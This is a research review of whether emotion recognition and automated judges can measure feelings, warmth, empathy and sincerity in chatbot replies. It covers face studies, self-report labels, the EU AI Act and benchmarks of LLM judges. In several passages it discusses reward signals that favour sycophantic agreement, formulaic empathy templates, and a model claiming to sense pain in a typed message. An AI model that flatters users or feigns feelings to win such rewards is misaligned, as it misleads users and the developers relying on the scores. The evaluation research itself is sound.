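Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and two colleagues replied to Barrett and colleagues in the same journal. They accept that faces don't match six emotions one to one, but think researchers were wrong to look for such a match. They argue that people have many more than six kinds of feeling, that these blend into each other, and that people express them through the voice, head and body as well as the face. A study that groups embarrassed smiles with delighted ones will find that smiles reveal little about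 what a person feels.

Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, trained a neural network to label expressions and ran it on about 6 million YouTube clips from 144 countries. Each of 16 kinds of expression tended to appear in particular situations, such as weddings or sporting competitions, and these associations were 70 percent preserved across 12 world regions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that faces vary without much pattern. But the study links expressions only to situations, since nobody asked the people in the clips how they felt.

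In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) showed people 2,185 short videos of events such as births, funerals and practical jokes, and recorded 45,231 reactions by webcam. Participants chose which of 34 emotions they felt and rated how strongly they felt each one. Human raters and a neural network described the participants' facial expressions, and a statistical model used those descriptions to predict the average feeling each video evoked.

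| Input to the model | Correlation with average feeling, United States | Correlation with average feeling, Japan |
|---|---|---|
| One viewer's recording | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Average over many viewers | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The lower row is the best evidence that faces carry specific emotional information. The model could distinguish at least 12 kinds of experience, and for amusement, disgust, joy and surprise the correlation exceeded 0.9 when all the countries were combined. The upper row measures how well one viewer's face predicts what viewers in general felt, not how well it reveals that viewer's own feeling. These can differ because people react differently to the same video. For example, someone who dislikes practical jokes may sincerely frown while everyone else laughs.

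Cowen and colleagues also predicted people's feelings from their own faces. About 70 percent of the variation in feelings that faces explained was specific to the individual, so a face reflects the person's own reaction and not only the video. The researchers couldn't tell how consistently people report their own feelings, so they give no figure for the accuracy of these predictions. The study therefore doesn't show whether software can read one person's feelings on one occasion, which is what a recruiter or teacher would want it to do.

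Participants also made their expressions partly for an audience. After some people in pilot tests mentioned holding back, the researchers told participants to react "in a way that would allow others to understand your feelings". Several of the researchers, including Cowen, also worked at Hume AI, which develops software for interpreting expressions, though the paper openly reports the weak results for single recordings.

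The evidence on culture partly supports both camps. A model trained on American faces failed on Japanese ones, with a correlation of 0.01. When Cowen and colleagues put both countries' expressions on a common scale of intensity, the correlation rose to 0.67. They conclude that the expressions mean much the same in both countries but that the Japanese participants, of whom there were only 61, showed many of them less strongly. That seems right for these two countries, but the American model would still have been useless in Japan without recalibration.

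A developer could compare two versions of an assistant fairly well by averaging the expressions of thousands of users, but a reward based on one user's face after one reply would be very noisy. Training on many replies would average out some of that noise, though not a bias that most users share, such as smiling out of politeness.

### Labels from observers and from the people themselves

Most emotion datasets record the emotions that annotators perceive in clips or sentences, not what the subject or writer felt, so a classifier trained on them learns perceived emotion. The network in the webcam study, for example, learned from 342,546 ratings of YouTube clips by English speakers in India. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression had similar meanings across the cultures it compared. This is convergent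 evidence about perception, but the result would look the same if everyone shared the same mistaken stereotype.

Testing whether such classifiers detect what people feel requires labels from the people themselves. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested models trained on observers' labels against speakers' self-reports of valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and activation, which runs from calm to agitated. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means that predictions and self-reports are identical and about 0 means that they are unrelated. Agreement was about 0 for activation and about 0.3 for valence, but for valence it rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the content was personally significant to the speaker.

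The result for activation is surprising, because agitation seems easy to hear. People may sound livelier than they feel, or feel tense and speak evenly. Part of the gap may also be an artifact of the measure, which penalizes predictions that are too high or too low on the scale even when they rise and fall with the self-reports. The result for personally significant content is more encouraging. It suggests that the link between outward signs and feelings is strong in some conditions and weak in others, so a single accuracy figure for a recognizer can't be right for every use.

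In text, too, the emotions that others infer can differ from those the writer reports. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared writers' emotion labels for their own texts with labels from human annotators and language models, and found significant misalignment for both. Human annotators matched the writer's labels more closely when they were demographically similar to the writer. That fits the idea that readers use their own experience to fill in what a text leaves out.

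In the customer service study *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants labeled the emotion in their own messages, and three annotators labeled the same messages. Some mismatches were common. Of all the messages that either the writer marked as annoyed or an annotator marked as neutral, 11.7 percent had both labels. Of those that either the writer marked as neutral or an annotator marked as expressing desire, 15.0 percent had both. A company that used annotators' labels to find unhappy customers would miss some of the annoyed ones.

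Self-reports are also imperfect, because people can be in an emotional state without noticing it, and some have trouble putting feelings into words. When an observer's judgment differs from a self-report, the observer isn't always wrong. Still, someone who was annoyed while writing a message has evidence of it that no annotator has.

Observers' labels are a defect for some purposes but not others. A developer who wants a synthetic voice to sound calm needs to know what listeners perceive, so listeners' labels are the right ones to use. Some developers already use speech-emotion recognizers as rewards. The same score is misleading if a developer treats it as evidence of what a user feels.

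### How far the criticism applies to text

The figures for faces don't apply directly to text, in which emotion is easier to read in some ways and harder in others. Words have conventional meanings, so someone who writes "I'm furious" has named an emotion, while someone who lowers their brow may only be reading small print. Most of Barrett and colleagues' criticism therefore doesn't apply to text if the aim is to measure expressed emotion.

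The criticism still applies to held emotion, and is in one respect stronger, because writers choose their words. A furious customer who needs help may type "Could you check again, please?", which lowers reliability. A calm customer who wants a refund may type "I'm furious", which lowers specificity. How often each happens depends on what the writer stands to gain.

People also control their facial expressions. The review describes an experiment in which preschool children expected a reward but unwrapped something disappointing, such as a pair of broken sunglasses. They smiled and thanked the adult who gave it to them, but they also looked down, slumped their shoulders and made negative remarks about the present, so an attentive adult had other evidence of how they felt. A typed "thank you, that really helped" doesn't show the user's posture or gaze, so a reward that inferred satisfaction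 from such messages would partly measure politeness.

Text usually comes with more context than a photograph. An LLM judge that reads a whole conversation has information about what happened to the person, which is the kind of information that observers of the actors relied on most. This probably makes its guesses more accurate on average, but it also allows the judge to score well without detecting anything about the individual. If the conversation mentions that someone's father has died, the judge can answer "grief" from general knowledge and will usually be right. It will be wrong about a person who feels mostly relief, unless that person says so. To test whether the judge detects individual feelings, a researcher could collect self-reports from people who reacted differently to the same event and check whether the judge's scores follow those differences.

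### What European law covers

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons (quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Act classifies emotion recognition outside the ban as high-risk, so it is legal but carries extra obligations.

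Recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, expresses serious concerns about the scientific basis of these systems. It lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalizability, the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues identified. It adds that expressions vary across cultures and situations, and within one individual. The second reason for the ban is the imbalance of power, which makes it hard for an employee or a student to refuse.

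The European Commission's guidelines separate detection from inference much as the psychologists do. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains that a system performs emotion recognition if it concludes that a person is happy, but not if it only identifies a smile. Under the guidelines, pain and fatigue don't count as emotions. Lawyers differ on whether the ban covers intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the relevant article of the AI Act mentions only emotions, while Freshfields points to a paragraph of the guidelines that extends the ban to intentions.

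CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* reports that the guidelines place systems that infer emotions from written text, without biometric data, outside the ban in Article 5(1)(f). Biometric data is data about a person's body or physical behavior, such as a face or a voice. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention it, but the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system does, and the Commission reads the ban in light of that definition. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could take a different view.

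The legal distinction between voice and text is somewhat arbitrary from a scientific point of view. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) discusses a technology company that wants to run sentiment analysis on sales calls to train its staff. As the Commission reads the Act, it would be illegal for software to infer a salesperson's frustration from their voice, but not from a transcript. Nothing in the research on self-reports suggests that the transcript would be a better guide to what the salesperson felt. The Commission's guidelines also allow a call center to track its customers' emotions by voice, but not its employees'.

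Most automated judges of chatbot replies fall outside these rules because they score text that a program wrote, so they don't infer a natural person's emotions. But the ban would probably apply if a system inferred employees' emotions from their voices as they talked to a workplace assistant, then used those emotions to reward the assistant's replies. It would probably apply even if the developer never looked at any individual employee's result.

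## Warmth and empathy: what automated scores capture

If automated judges work for any social quality, they should work for warmth and expressed empathy in a chatbot's replies, because most of what they rate is in the words. Rating these qualities is easier than reading faces, which requires software to guess at the feeling behind an expression.

### Warmth, empathy and their neighbors

The social psychologists Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy and colleagues proposed the stereotype content model in the early 2000s. In this model, people judge others on warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can act on their intentions). Under this definition, a reply is warm to the degree that it leads people to infer friendly and helpful intent, even if it shows no understanding of the person's situation.

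*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) defines empathic communication as responding to someone's feelings and point of view in a way meant to make them feel understood. By this definition, expressed empathy has to address the particular person and their trouble, not just show goodwill.

Warmth and empathy often appear together with politeness, agreement and understanding, so the five are easy to confuse. Suppose someone writes, "My sister hasn't answered me since I sold Mum's piano. She's being ridiculous." Each of the invented replies below shows mainly one of these qualities.

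| Quality | Reply |
|---|---|
| Politeness | Thank you for your message. Please let me know how I can help. |
| Agreement | Yes, she's being ridiculous. |
| Warmth | I'm really glad you told me. I'm here whenever you want to talk. |
| Understanding | She probably minds that you didn't ask her first. |
| Expressed empathy | It must hurt to be shut out over something you thought was just a chore. |

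The reply that shows understanding might be the most useful of the five and still annoy the writer. The reply that agrees might please the writer but make the quarrel worse. A judge that counts agreement as warmth would reward sycophancy. If it counts warmth as understanding, it would reward a warm reply that could answer any message.

### Where judges match the experts

The best evidence for LLM judges comes from a 2026 study by Kumar and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They took 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. Three experts, a larger group of crowdworkers and three language models rated the conversations on 21 questions from four frameworks. Three of the questions came from EPITOME. Others cover, for example, whether the reply would make the person feel validated, or whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice.

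Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The median kappa across the 21 questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts' median rating and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only 0.33 between the experts' median rating and the crowdworkers.

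The comparison behind these figures favors the model, which seems to come out slightly ahead of the experts. Kumar and colleagues compared each expert with one other expert but the model with the median of three, and pooled ratings are more consistent than individual ones. If single experts correlate with each other at *r*, another equally good expert should correlate with the average of *k* experts at *r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.58 and *k* = 3, that gives about 0.68. This estimate is rough because it treats kappa as a correlation and the median as an average, but it suggests that a fourth expert would have scored slightly above Gemini's 0.60. The phrase "almost as well as human experts" in Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) is about right.

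The median also hides large differences between questions.

| What the question asks about the reply | Between experts (median) | Gemini with the experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages the person to elaborate | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Explores experiences and feelings (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Paraphrases to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Communicates understanding (EPITOME's Interpretations) | 0.29 | 0.59 |
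| Shows understanding of feelings, as a single "empathy" rating | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Agreement is high when raters can see the answer in the transcript, such as whether a reply asks a question or gives advice. Agreement falls when they have to infer what the supporter meant or how the other person would feel. On Interpretations, the experts barely agreed with one another, so Gemini's 0.59 is hard to interpret because it measures agreement with the middle of three very different ratings.

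The low figure for dismissiveness is more worrying, because the experts did much better on the same conversations. In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, while the others read it as validating, encouraging or showing understanding. A judge that misses dismissals can still rank good replies above mediocre ones, but a training signal also has to identify bad ones.

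Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. They found strong interpretations in 50 percent of the EPITOME conversations, compared with the experts' 20 percent. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers gave credit for good intentions. A classifier trained on EPITOME's crowd labels probably learns to rate just as generously.

### Nine questions, one answer

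Many of the questions measured nearly the same thing. Kumar and colleagues calculated a variance inflation factor for each, which is 1 / (1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of variation in one rating that the other ratings predict. A factor above 10 means that the others predict more than 90 percent of that variation. The factor exceeded 10 for all three questions in one framework and for eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy, which has separate questions about how understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen the person would feel.

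The overlap appears in the experts' ratings, so it isn't peculiar to language models. Perhaps replies that make people feel accepted also make them feel seen, or the words are close to synonyms, or the experts formed one impression and repeated it, as the schoolchildren did when they rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty. In any case, a developer who averages nine such ratings has roughly one measurement with less noise. A reward built from them can't train a model to show more acceptance and less flattery if the two rise together.

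The experts' ratings also agreed poorly with those of the people who received the support. Recipients had rated the replies on six of the Perceived Empathy questions, and their median agreement was 0.33 with the crowdworkers but only 0.11 with the experts. Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowdworkers may both tend to rate everything kindly. Still, a judge's scores could agree closely with experts' and be a poor measure of how the recipient felt.

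### Judges agree on tone and disagree on understanding

In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) studied whether adjusting a language model's internal activity makes its replies more empathetic. Jisun first tested whether the scores used to measure empathy would register a change if one occurred. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and a model from Moonshot, rated replies from 1 to 7 on tone (from cold to strongly warm) and on understanding (from none to deep). A version of EPITOME's classifier, retrained on EPITOME's Reddit data, also rated the replies.

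The first test was a positive control, which checks whether a score detects a difference that the researcher has good reason to expect. If a score hasn't passed such a test, its failure to find other differences is not reassuring. Jisun compared replies to emotional messages with replies to neutral ones, such as factual questions. The table gives the gap between the two groups in standard deviations.

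| Model that wrote the replies | Tone, GPT-4o | Tone, Moonshot | Understanding, GPT-4o | Understanding, Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.16 | 3.19 | 2.65 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.26 | 2.98 | 3.25 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 3.65 | 3.26 | 2.68 | 1.53 |

Both judges' tone scores clearly separated the groups. The understanding scores from Moonshot's model did so only for Gemma's replies. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (on the same scale as kappa), was between 0.70 and 0.84 for tone. For understanding, it was 0.44 on Gemma's replies, 0.24 on Llama's and −0.02 on Qwen's.

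The control is less reliable for understanding than for tone, because a good answer to a factual question arguably shows understanding of the question. Moonshot's model may have rated answers higher for that reason. Alternatively, a warm tone may have raised GPT-4o's ratings for understanding. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, the two judges evidently measured different things, even though they used the same scale with the same descriptions at each end.

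Telling a condolence from a factual answer is also a very coarse test. For a finer test, Jisun wrote 16 pairs of replies to emotional messages. The replies in each pair had the same sympathetic opening and closing, but in the middle, one named the person's particular experience and the other offered a generic acknowledgment. A score should differ between the two replies if it measures understanding, but not if it measures only tone.

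Jisun gave these pairs to the classifier but not to the LLM judges. The classifier's understanding score was higher for the more specific reply in 11 of 16 pairs, by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 2, which could easily be chance. The result was weak partly because the classifier had stopped using the middle of its scale. Across 617 test replies it never predicted a 1 for Interpretations, though its accuracy was 82 percent. Because it predicted either no understanding or a lot, it couldn't reward a small improvement.

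Six volunteers did no better when they compared eight pairs of replies that differed in warmth and eight that differed in understanding. They picked the warmer reply in 23 of 42 choices and the more understanding reply in 21 of 47, about what chance would produce. People may still be able to perceive such differences, since the volunteers were untrained and may not have shared one researcher's idea of a more understanding reply. Even so, this panel couldn't settle whether Jisun's intervention worked. In Qwen, the intervention had raised the classifier's tone score by 0.29 on the same 0-to-2 scale, so a developer looking only at the classifier would have reported a warmer model. But the volunteers preferred the adjusted reply 13 times, the original 16 times and neither 19 times.

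When Jisun replaced the person's message with a constant placeholder, the classifier separated the two groups by tone just as well as before, so its tone score hardly depends on what the person said. GPT-4o's understanding score rose with reply length, by 0.0067 points for each extra word. An intervention in Gemma that cut replies from about 100 words to 66 lowered that score by 0.40, but the drop shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.13 once Jisun adjusted for length and prompt.

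*Reading between the lines* (2026) reports that language models match or exceed people at inferring emotions from text. The harder problem may be that there is no shared standard for when a reply has shown understanding, which would also explain why Kumar and colleagues' experts disagreed about it.

### A warmth score that prefers "OK."

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies how warmth training affects accuracy, but it also compares seven automated evaluators with human judgments. People rated replies for empathy from 1 to 5. They used the scale very differently but tended to agree on which of two replies was more empathetic, so the researchers tested whether each evaluator put pairs in the same order as people did.

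Every question came with three replies: an empathetic one, a colder one of about the same length and with about the same practical content, and a short neutral one. In one case, someone has packed all the kitchen utensils before moving and has no fork for a takeout meal. The empathetic reply begins by saying how frustrating that is and ends with "Don't be too hard on yourself." The colder one begins, "These things happen to everyone." Both suggest using chopsticks or asking a neighbor.

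The table shows how often four of the evaluators agreed with people, as a percentage of pairs. Shi and colleagues trained the classifier on about 45,000 rated texts.

| Evaluator | Empathetic or colder reply, similar length | Empathetic or short neutral reply | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7 | 99.7 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.2 | 98.7 | 77.9 |
| Shi and colleagues' classifier | 60.7 | 90.7 | 75.7 |
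| SocioT Warmth | 50.7 | 11.7 | 31.2 |

SocioT Warmth, which Myra Cheng, Sunny Yu and Dan Jurafsky introduced in 2025, is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and doesn't use a rubric. Higher values are supposed to indicate warmer language. Its average agreement is 31 percent, while guessing would give about 50. A result that far below 50 percent means the metric regularly orders replies backwards, and reversing every verdict would raise its agreement to nearly 69 percent.

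Shi and colleagues found the likely reason by scoring a few short phrases. "OK." scored 0.153 and "Just OK." scored 0.187, while a reply that called the situation really tough, said sorry and offered to listen scored lowest, at 0.091. For short texts, the score seems to fall as length increases, which explains why the short neutral reply nearly always scored higher. With length held constant, the score performed at about chance level. It may still be useful when averaged over many replies, since the average rose in all three models that Shi and colleagues trained to be warmer, though changes in length could have contributed to the rise.

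The LLM judges' scores of 78 and 80 percent average a nearly perfect result on easy pairs with a weak one on hard pairs. In the easy pairs, the empathetic reply was both warmer and longer, so a program that always picked the longer reply would also have done very well. On matched replies to everyday questions, such as the one about the fork, GPT-4o agreed with people 50 percent of the time and Gemini 54.5 percent. Both reached about 70 percent on matched replies to factual questions asked in an emotional way. Shi and colleagues counted near-ties as disagreements, which lowers all these figures, so the judges may be somewhat better than the figures indicate.

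The hard pairs matter more for training because a policy's competing replies to one message usually resemble each other. A conventional accuracy check reveals little about how well a classifier orders such pairs. This classifier's scores correlated 0.82 with human ratings on held-out text, yet it ordered only 61 percent of the matched pairs correctly.

### Raters with psychiatric training

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) made the largest comparison of LLM and expert ratings. Its dataset, MentalAlign-70k, has 1,000 mental health messages with ten replies each, nine by language models and one from the original human-written data. Three people with formal psychiatric training and four LLM judges rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

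All four judges rated empathy higher than the experts did, by between 0.58 points (OpenAI's o4-mini) and 0.82 points (GPT-4o). Group-based training uses only differences from the group's average, so a constant excess does no harm, but a policy learns nothing when every reward is the same. The judges' ratings also bunched up near the top of the scale, which shrank the differences between replies. The experts gave the replies of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash average empathy ratings of 4.60, 4.36 and 4.30, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them 4.98, 4.96 and 4.97. The gap between the highest and lowest averages was 0.30 for the experts and 0.02 for Claude.

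The judges ranked the nine models by empathy in much the same way as the experts did, with a consistency between 0.84 and 0.91. That figure compares averages over roughly a thousand replies, though, and it rests on only nine models. For GPT-4o, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.33 to 0.89. A training signal has to score single replies, and the published error figures allow an estimate of how well the judges did that. If *r* is the correlation between a judge and the experts, then

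mean squared error = (average excess)² + (experts' SD)² + (judge's SD)² − 2*r* × (experts' SD) × (judge's SD),

where SD is the standard deviation. For GPT-4o on empathy this is 1.391 = 0.817² + 0.975² + 0.603² − 2*r* × 0.975 × 0.603, which makes *r* about 0.50. The same calculation for three of the qualities gives these ranges.

| Quality | Correlation with experts on single replies, across the four judges |
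|---|---|
| Guidance (clear, usable advice) | 0.53–0.61 |
| Empathy | 0.47–0.50 |
| Understanding | 0.33–0.47 |

Noise in the experts' ratings lowers all of these numbers. Advice is still the easiest to score and understanding the hardest. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 is quite usable for comparing two models over thousands of replies, but weak for assessing a single reply to a distressed person.

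### The template that people like

If judges respond mostly to tone and visible tactics, a reply can score well by using the right tactics in the right order. Language models already write this way. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) sorted the contents of supportive messages into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing, giving advice and disclosing a similar experience. They coded 4,555 replies to Reddit posts, 3,265 of them by six language models and the rest by people.

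They then looked for sequences in the replies. A typical model reply may open with a phrase like "I'm really sorry to hear that". It alternates between paraphrasing the person's post and validating their feelings, then moves on to advice and information tied back to the post, with encouragement mixed in. In the first study, this template fitted 83 to 90 percent of the models' replies and 40 percent of replies by hired writers with a background in psychology. In the second, with newer models, it fitted 60 to 83 percent of the models' replies and 6 percent of highly rated Reddit comments. Where it fitted a model's reply, it accounted for most of the text.

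Independent raters in the first study scored the models' replies higher for empathy than the human replies, with averages of 4.14 to 4.20 compared with 3.71. The template is also reasonable, since many listening courses teach paraphrasing and validation. But raters who judge each reply by itself can't detect that the last forty followed the same template, and neither can an automated judge that scores one reply at a time. A person who talks to a chatbot every evening can, and may start to find the replies formulaic.

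In a small example from Jisun's experiment, a user typed, "My sibling won't talk to me after our argument last year." One version of the model's reply opened with "I'm so sorry to hear that you're going through this", and another with "I can sense the pain in your voice", even though the message was text. The two replies made the same rhetorical moves in mostly different words, and GPT-4o gave them nearly identical ratings.

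The template leaves out questions, which in the first study appeared in about 6 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 11 percent of Llama's and 1 percent of Qwen's. Experts and LLM judges agree closely on whether a reply asks the person to say more, so a developer who wanted less formulaic support could reward such questions with some confidence. The reward would stop being useful if the policy learned to end every reply with a question.

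### A warm reply that misreads the problem

Suppose someone writes: "I got the promotion. Everyone keeps congratulating me and I feel sick. On Monday I become the boss of the man who taught me the job, and he applied for it too." An assistant produces two replies.

- **Reply A:** "Congratulations! I'm so sorry you're feeling this way. You must be terrified of not being good enough, and that's completely normal. They chose you for a reason, and you deserve this."
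- **Reply B:** "So on Monday you'll be managing someone who taught you and wanted the job himself. Have the two of you talked since you heard?"

Reply A is plainly warmer, and a warmth score that ranks it first is correct. But Reply A addresses self-doubt, which the writer hasn't expressed. The writer feels guilty or awkward toward a particular man, and more congratulations won't help with that. Reply B contains no sympathy, but it correctly identifies the problem.

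On EPITOME's scales, Reply A would earn 2 for emotional reaction. A rater who looked only at its form would also give it 2 for interpretation, because "You must be terrified" names a specific feeling, for a total of 4. Reply B would earn 0 for emotional reaction, perhaps 1 for restating the situation, and 1 or 2 for its question, for a total of 2 or 3. But Reply A names the wrong feeling, which a rater can discover only by comparing it with the original message. A rater who noticed this would give its interpretation 0, reducing its total to 2 and removing its lead.

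The classifier's tone score would almost certainly favor Reply A, since that score barely changes when the message is missing. An LLM judge might well catch the error, because it reads the whole exchange and can infer feelings from text. But two LLM judges would be more likely to agree that Reply A is warm than to agree on how much understanding it shows. PERM's harmonic mean lets one low grade pull down the total, but this would help only if the judge gave Reply A a low grade for understanding.

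A developer can test whether a judge's understanding score measures understanding by keeping both replies and changing the message. The new message reads, "I got the promotion. Everyone keeps congratulating me and I feel sick. I've never managed anyone, and I think they picked the wrong person." Now Reply A fits, and Reply B refers to a colleague who isn't in the message. The warmth scores should stay roughly the same, because the replies haven't changed, but the understanding scores should swap. If they don't, the understanding score is measuring tone. The test needs no human ratings, because the developer knows which message each reply was written for. Repeating it with a few hundred messages would show how often the understanding scores swap as they should.

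## Sincerity: whether any score of a reply can measure it

A reply is sincere if the speaker has the belief, feeling or intention it expresses. Evidence of sincerity, like evidence of held empathy, therefore has to come largely from outside the reply. Swapping the message that a reply answers can test a score of understanding, but not a score of sincerity.

### What sincerity is

The standard definition of sincerity comes from speech act theory, the study of what people do by speaking, such as promising or apologizing. Searle observes in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* that each of these acts expresses a psychological state. Asserting something expresses a belief, promising an intention, and apologizing regret. He calls the expressed state the act's sincerity condition. Speakers who lack the state still express it, but insincerely. By this definition, "I'm so glad you told me" always expresses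 gladness but is sincere only if the speaker is glad.

In *Truth and truthfulness*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2002) wrote about "virtues of truth", the qualities people show in wanting to know the truth, finding it out and telling it to others, and named two, Accuracy and Sincerity. The New York Review of Books summarizes Accuracy as basing beliefs on the best evidence one can reasonably get and resisting wishful thinking, and Sincerity as expressing what one really believes and avoiding deception. A program that checks facts measures neither virtue directly, because a careless speaker or a liar can still happen to say something true.

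People can also be wrong about their own minds. Eriksson (2009), in *Straight talk*, imagines Michael, who mistakenly believes that he likes cherries and says, "Cherries, yummy". Michael fails Searle's condition because he expresses a liking he doesn't have, although he is hiding nothing. Eriksson describes a rival conception in which speakers are sincere if they present themselves as they believe themselves to be, which Michael does.

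In *Sincerity and Authenticity*, the critic Lionel Trilling defined sincerity as a "congruence between avowal and actual feeling". He noticed that announcing sincerity tends to weaken it. "I sincerely believe" carries less weight than "I believe", and "Yours sincerely" means nearly the opposite of "Yours". An automated judge that gave credit for words like "truly" and "honestly" would therefore reward wording that tends to make a reply seem less sincere. Trilling also thought that because society expects people to appear sincere, they act the part of a sincere person even when they mean what they say. Others may then call their sincerity inauthentic, because authenticity is the stricter demand that the self a person expresses be their own.

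Insincerity doesn't require a lie. In *On Bullshit*, Frankfurt retells a story about Fania Pascal, who told Ludwig Wittgenstein just after having her tonsils out that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted, because she didn't know what such a dog feels. Pascal wasn't lying, since she did feel bad. But Frankfurt takes Wittgenstein's objection to be that she described her feeling without caring whether the description was correct. Frankfurt considers this indifference to how things really are the essence of bullshit.

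Sincerity is easily confused with four other qualities. Each invented speaker in the table is sincere in Searle's sense but lacks the quality named in the first column.

| Quality | What it requires | Sincere without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Beliefs formed with care for the truth | "The last train is at midnight," from someone who never checked the timetable |
| Honesty, in the broad sense | Not misleading people, even by leaving things out | "The kitchen is brand new," from a seller who keeps quiet about the damp |
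| Warmth | Signs of friendly intent | "I'm still angry with you." |
| Authenticity | A self that is one's own | "I'm delighted you came," from a host who has learned to feel whatever good hosts are supposed to feel |

### What a judge can see in the text

Someone who gives the wrong time for a train by mistake believes what they say. A judge that knows the timetable can find the error, but it can't tell from the sentence whether the speaker made a mistake or wanted the listener to miss the train. Frankfurt makes the general point that no property of a statement, including its falsity, is enough to make it a lie, because the speaker must also be in a certain state of mind.

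A preprinted condolence card that reads "With deepest sympathy" is a harder case, because someone at the card company wrote the words without knowing who would die. The sender adopts them by signing. Eriksson thinks it plausible that some words, such as "Sorry", express a feeling by convention, whether or not the speaker is trying to show one. If so, the card expresses sympathy, and the sender's feelings determine whether it is sincere. A judge can recognize the phrase as conventional, but that is poor evidence of insincerity, since people often fall back on set phrases when they are upset. The sender's presence at the funeral would be better evidence of sincerity, but the judge can't learn about that from the card's text.

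An actor who says "I never loved you" on stage is neither sincere nor insincere, because the actor isn't telling anyone anything. Moran (2005), in *Problems of Sincerity*, describes a case between acting and lying. A student in an oral exam gives the lectures' account of the causes of the American Civil War without finding it convincing. Moran argues that the student makes real but insincere assertions and deceives nobody, because the teacher only wants to know whether the student followed the course. A judge that read the answer without knowing about the exam would take it for the student's opinion.

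Tactful omissions are also difficult, because the judge needs information about what was left out. Suppose a dinner guest who liked only the soup tells the host, "The soup was wonderful." The guest believes this, so the remark meets Searle's condition, but it might still fall short of Sincerity in Williams's sense if the guest wants the host to conclude that the whole dinner was good. For a chatbot, the developer can sometimes supply this information by showing the judge the private product details that the chatbot had when it answered.

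When a language model writes "I'm so glad you told me", a judge can identify the expression of gladness and rate its warmth, but it can't detect whether there is any gladness behind it. Occasionally the wording reveals a problem. In Jisun's experiment, a model answered a typed message with "I can sense the pain in your voice", so, like Pascal, it described something it had no access to. A judge that reads both messages can catch such slips, but a reply without them isn't necessarily sincere. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing and whose flaw, as Prospect quotes him, is "how it was made".

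### How well people and programs detect insincerity

Evidence on lie detection suggests that people can't reliably recognize insincerity, which makes their labels a doubtful basis for training an automated judge. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without special aids or training. The judges were right 54 percent of the time on average, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They correctly classified 61 percent of truths but only 47 percent of lies. Police officers and psychologists do no better than students.

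As with inferring anger from scowls, most detections of lies would be wrong where lies are uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 statements were lies, judges who flag 47% of lies and 39% of truths would flag 47 lies and 351 truths, so about seven out of eight accusations would be wrong.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) examines whether people miss lies because they rely on the wrong cues or because lies have few reliable cues. People have strong ideas about what liars are like. Across studies, the impression that someone is incompetent correlated 0.59 with the judgment that they are lying. If people are using the wrong cues, a program trained on known lies could learn better ones, but a larger program won't help much if there are few cues to learn.

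Text has no vocal or facial cues, and the cues it does contain may be specific to a topic. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to distinguish real hotel reviews from reviews by people who never stayed at the hotel. It might learn that real guests mention the size of the bathroom, which could make it quite accurate on hotel reviews but would be useless for judging apologies or condolences. To find out whether the classifier detects insincerity in general, the developer would have to test it on topics absent from its training data.

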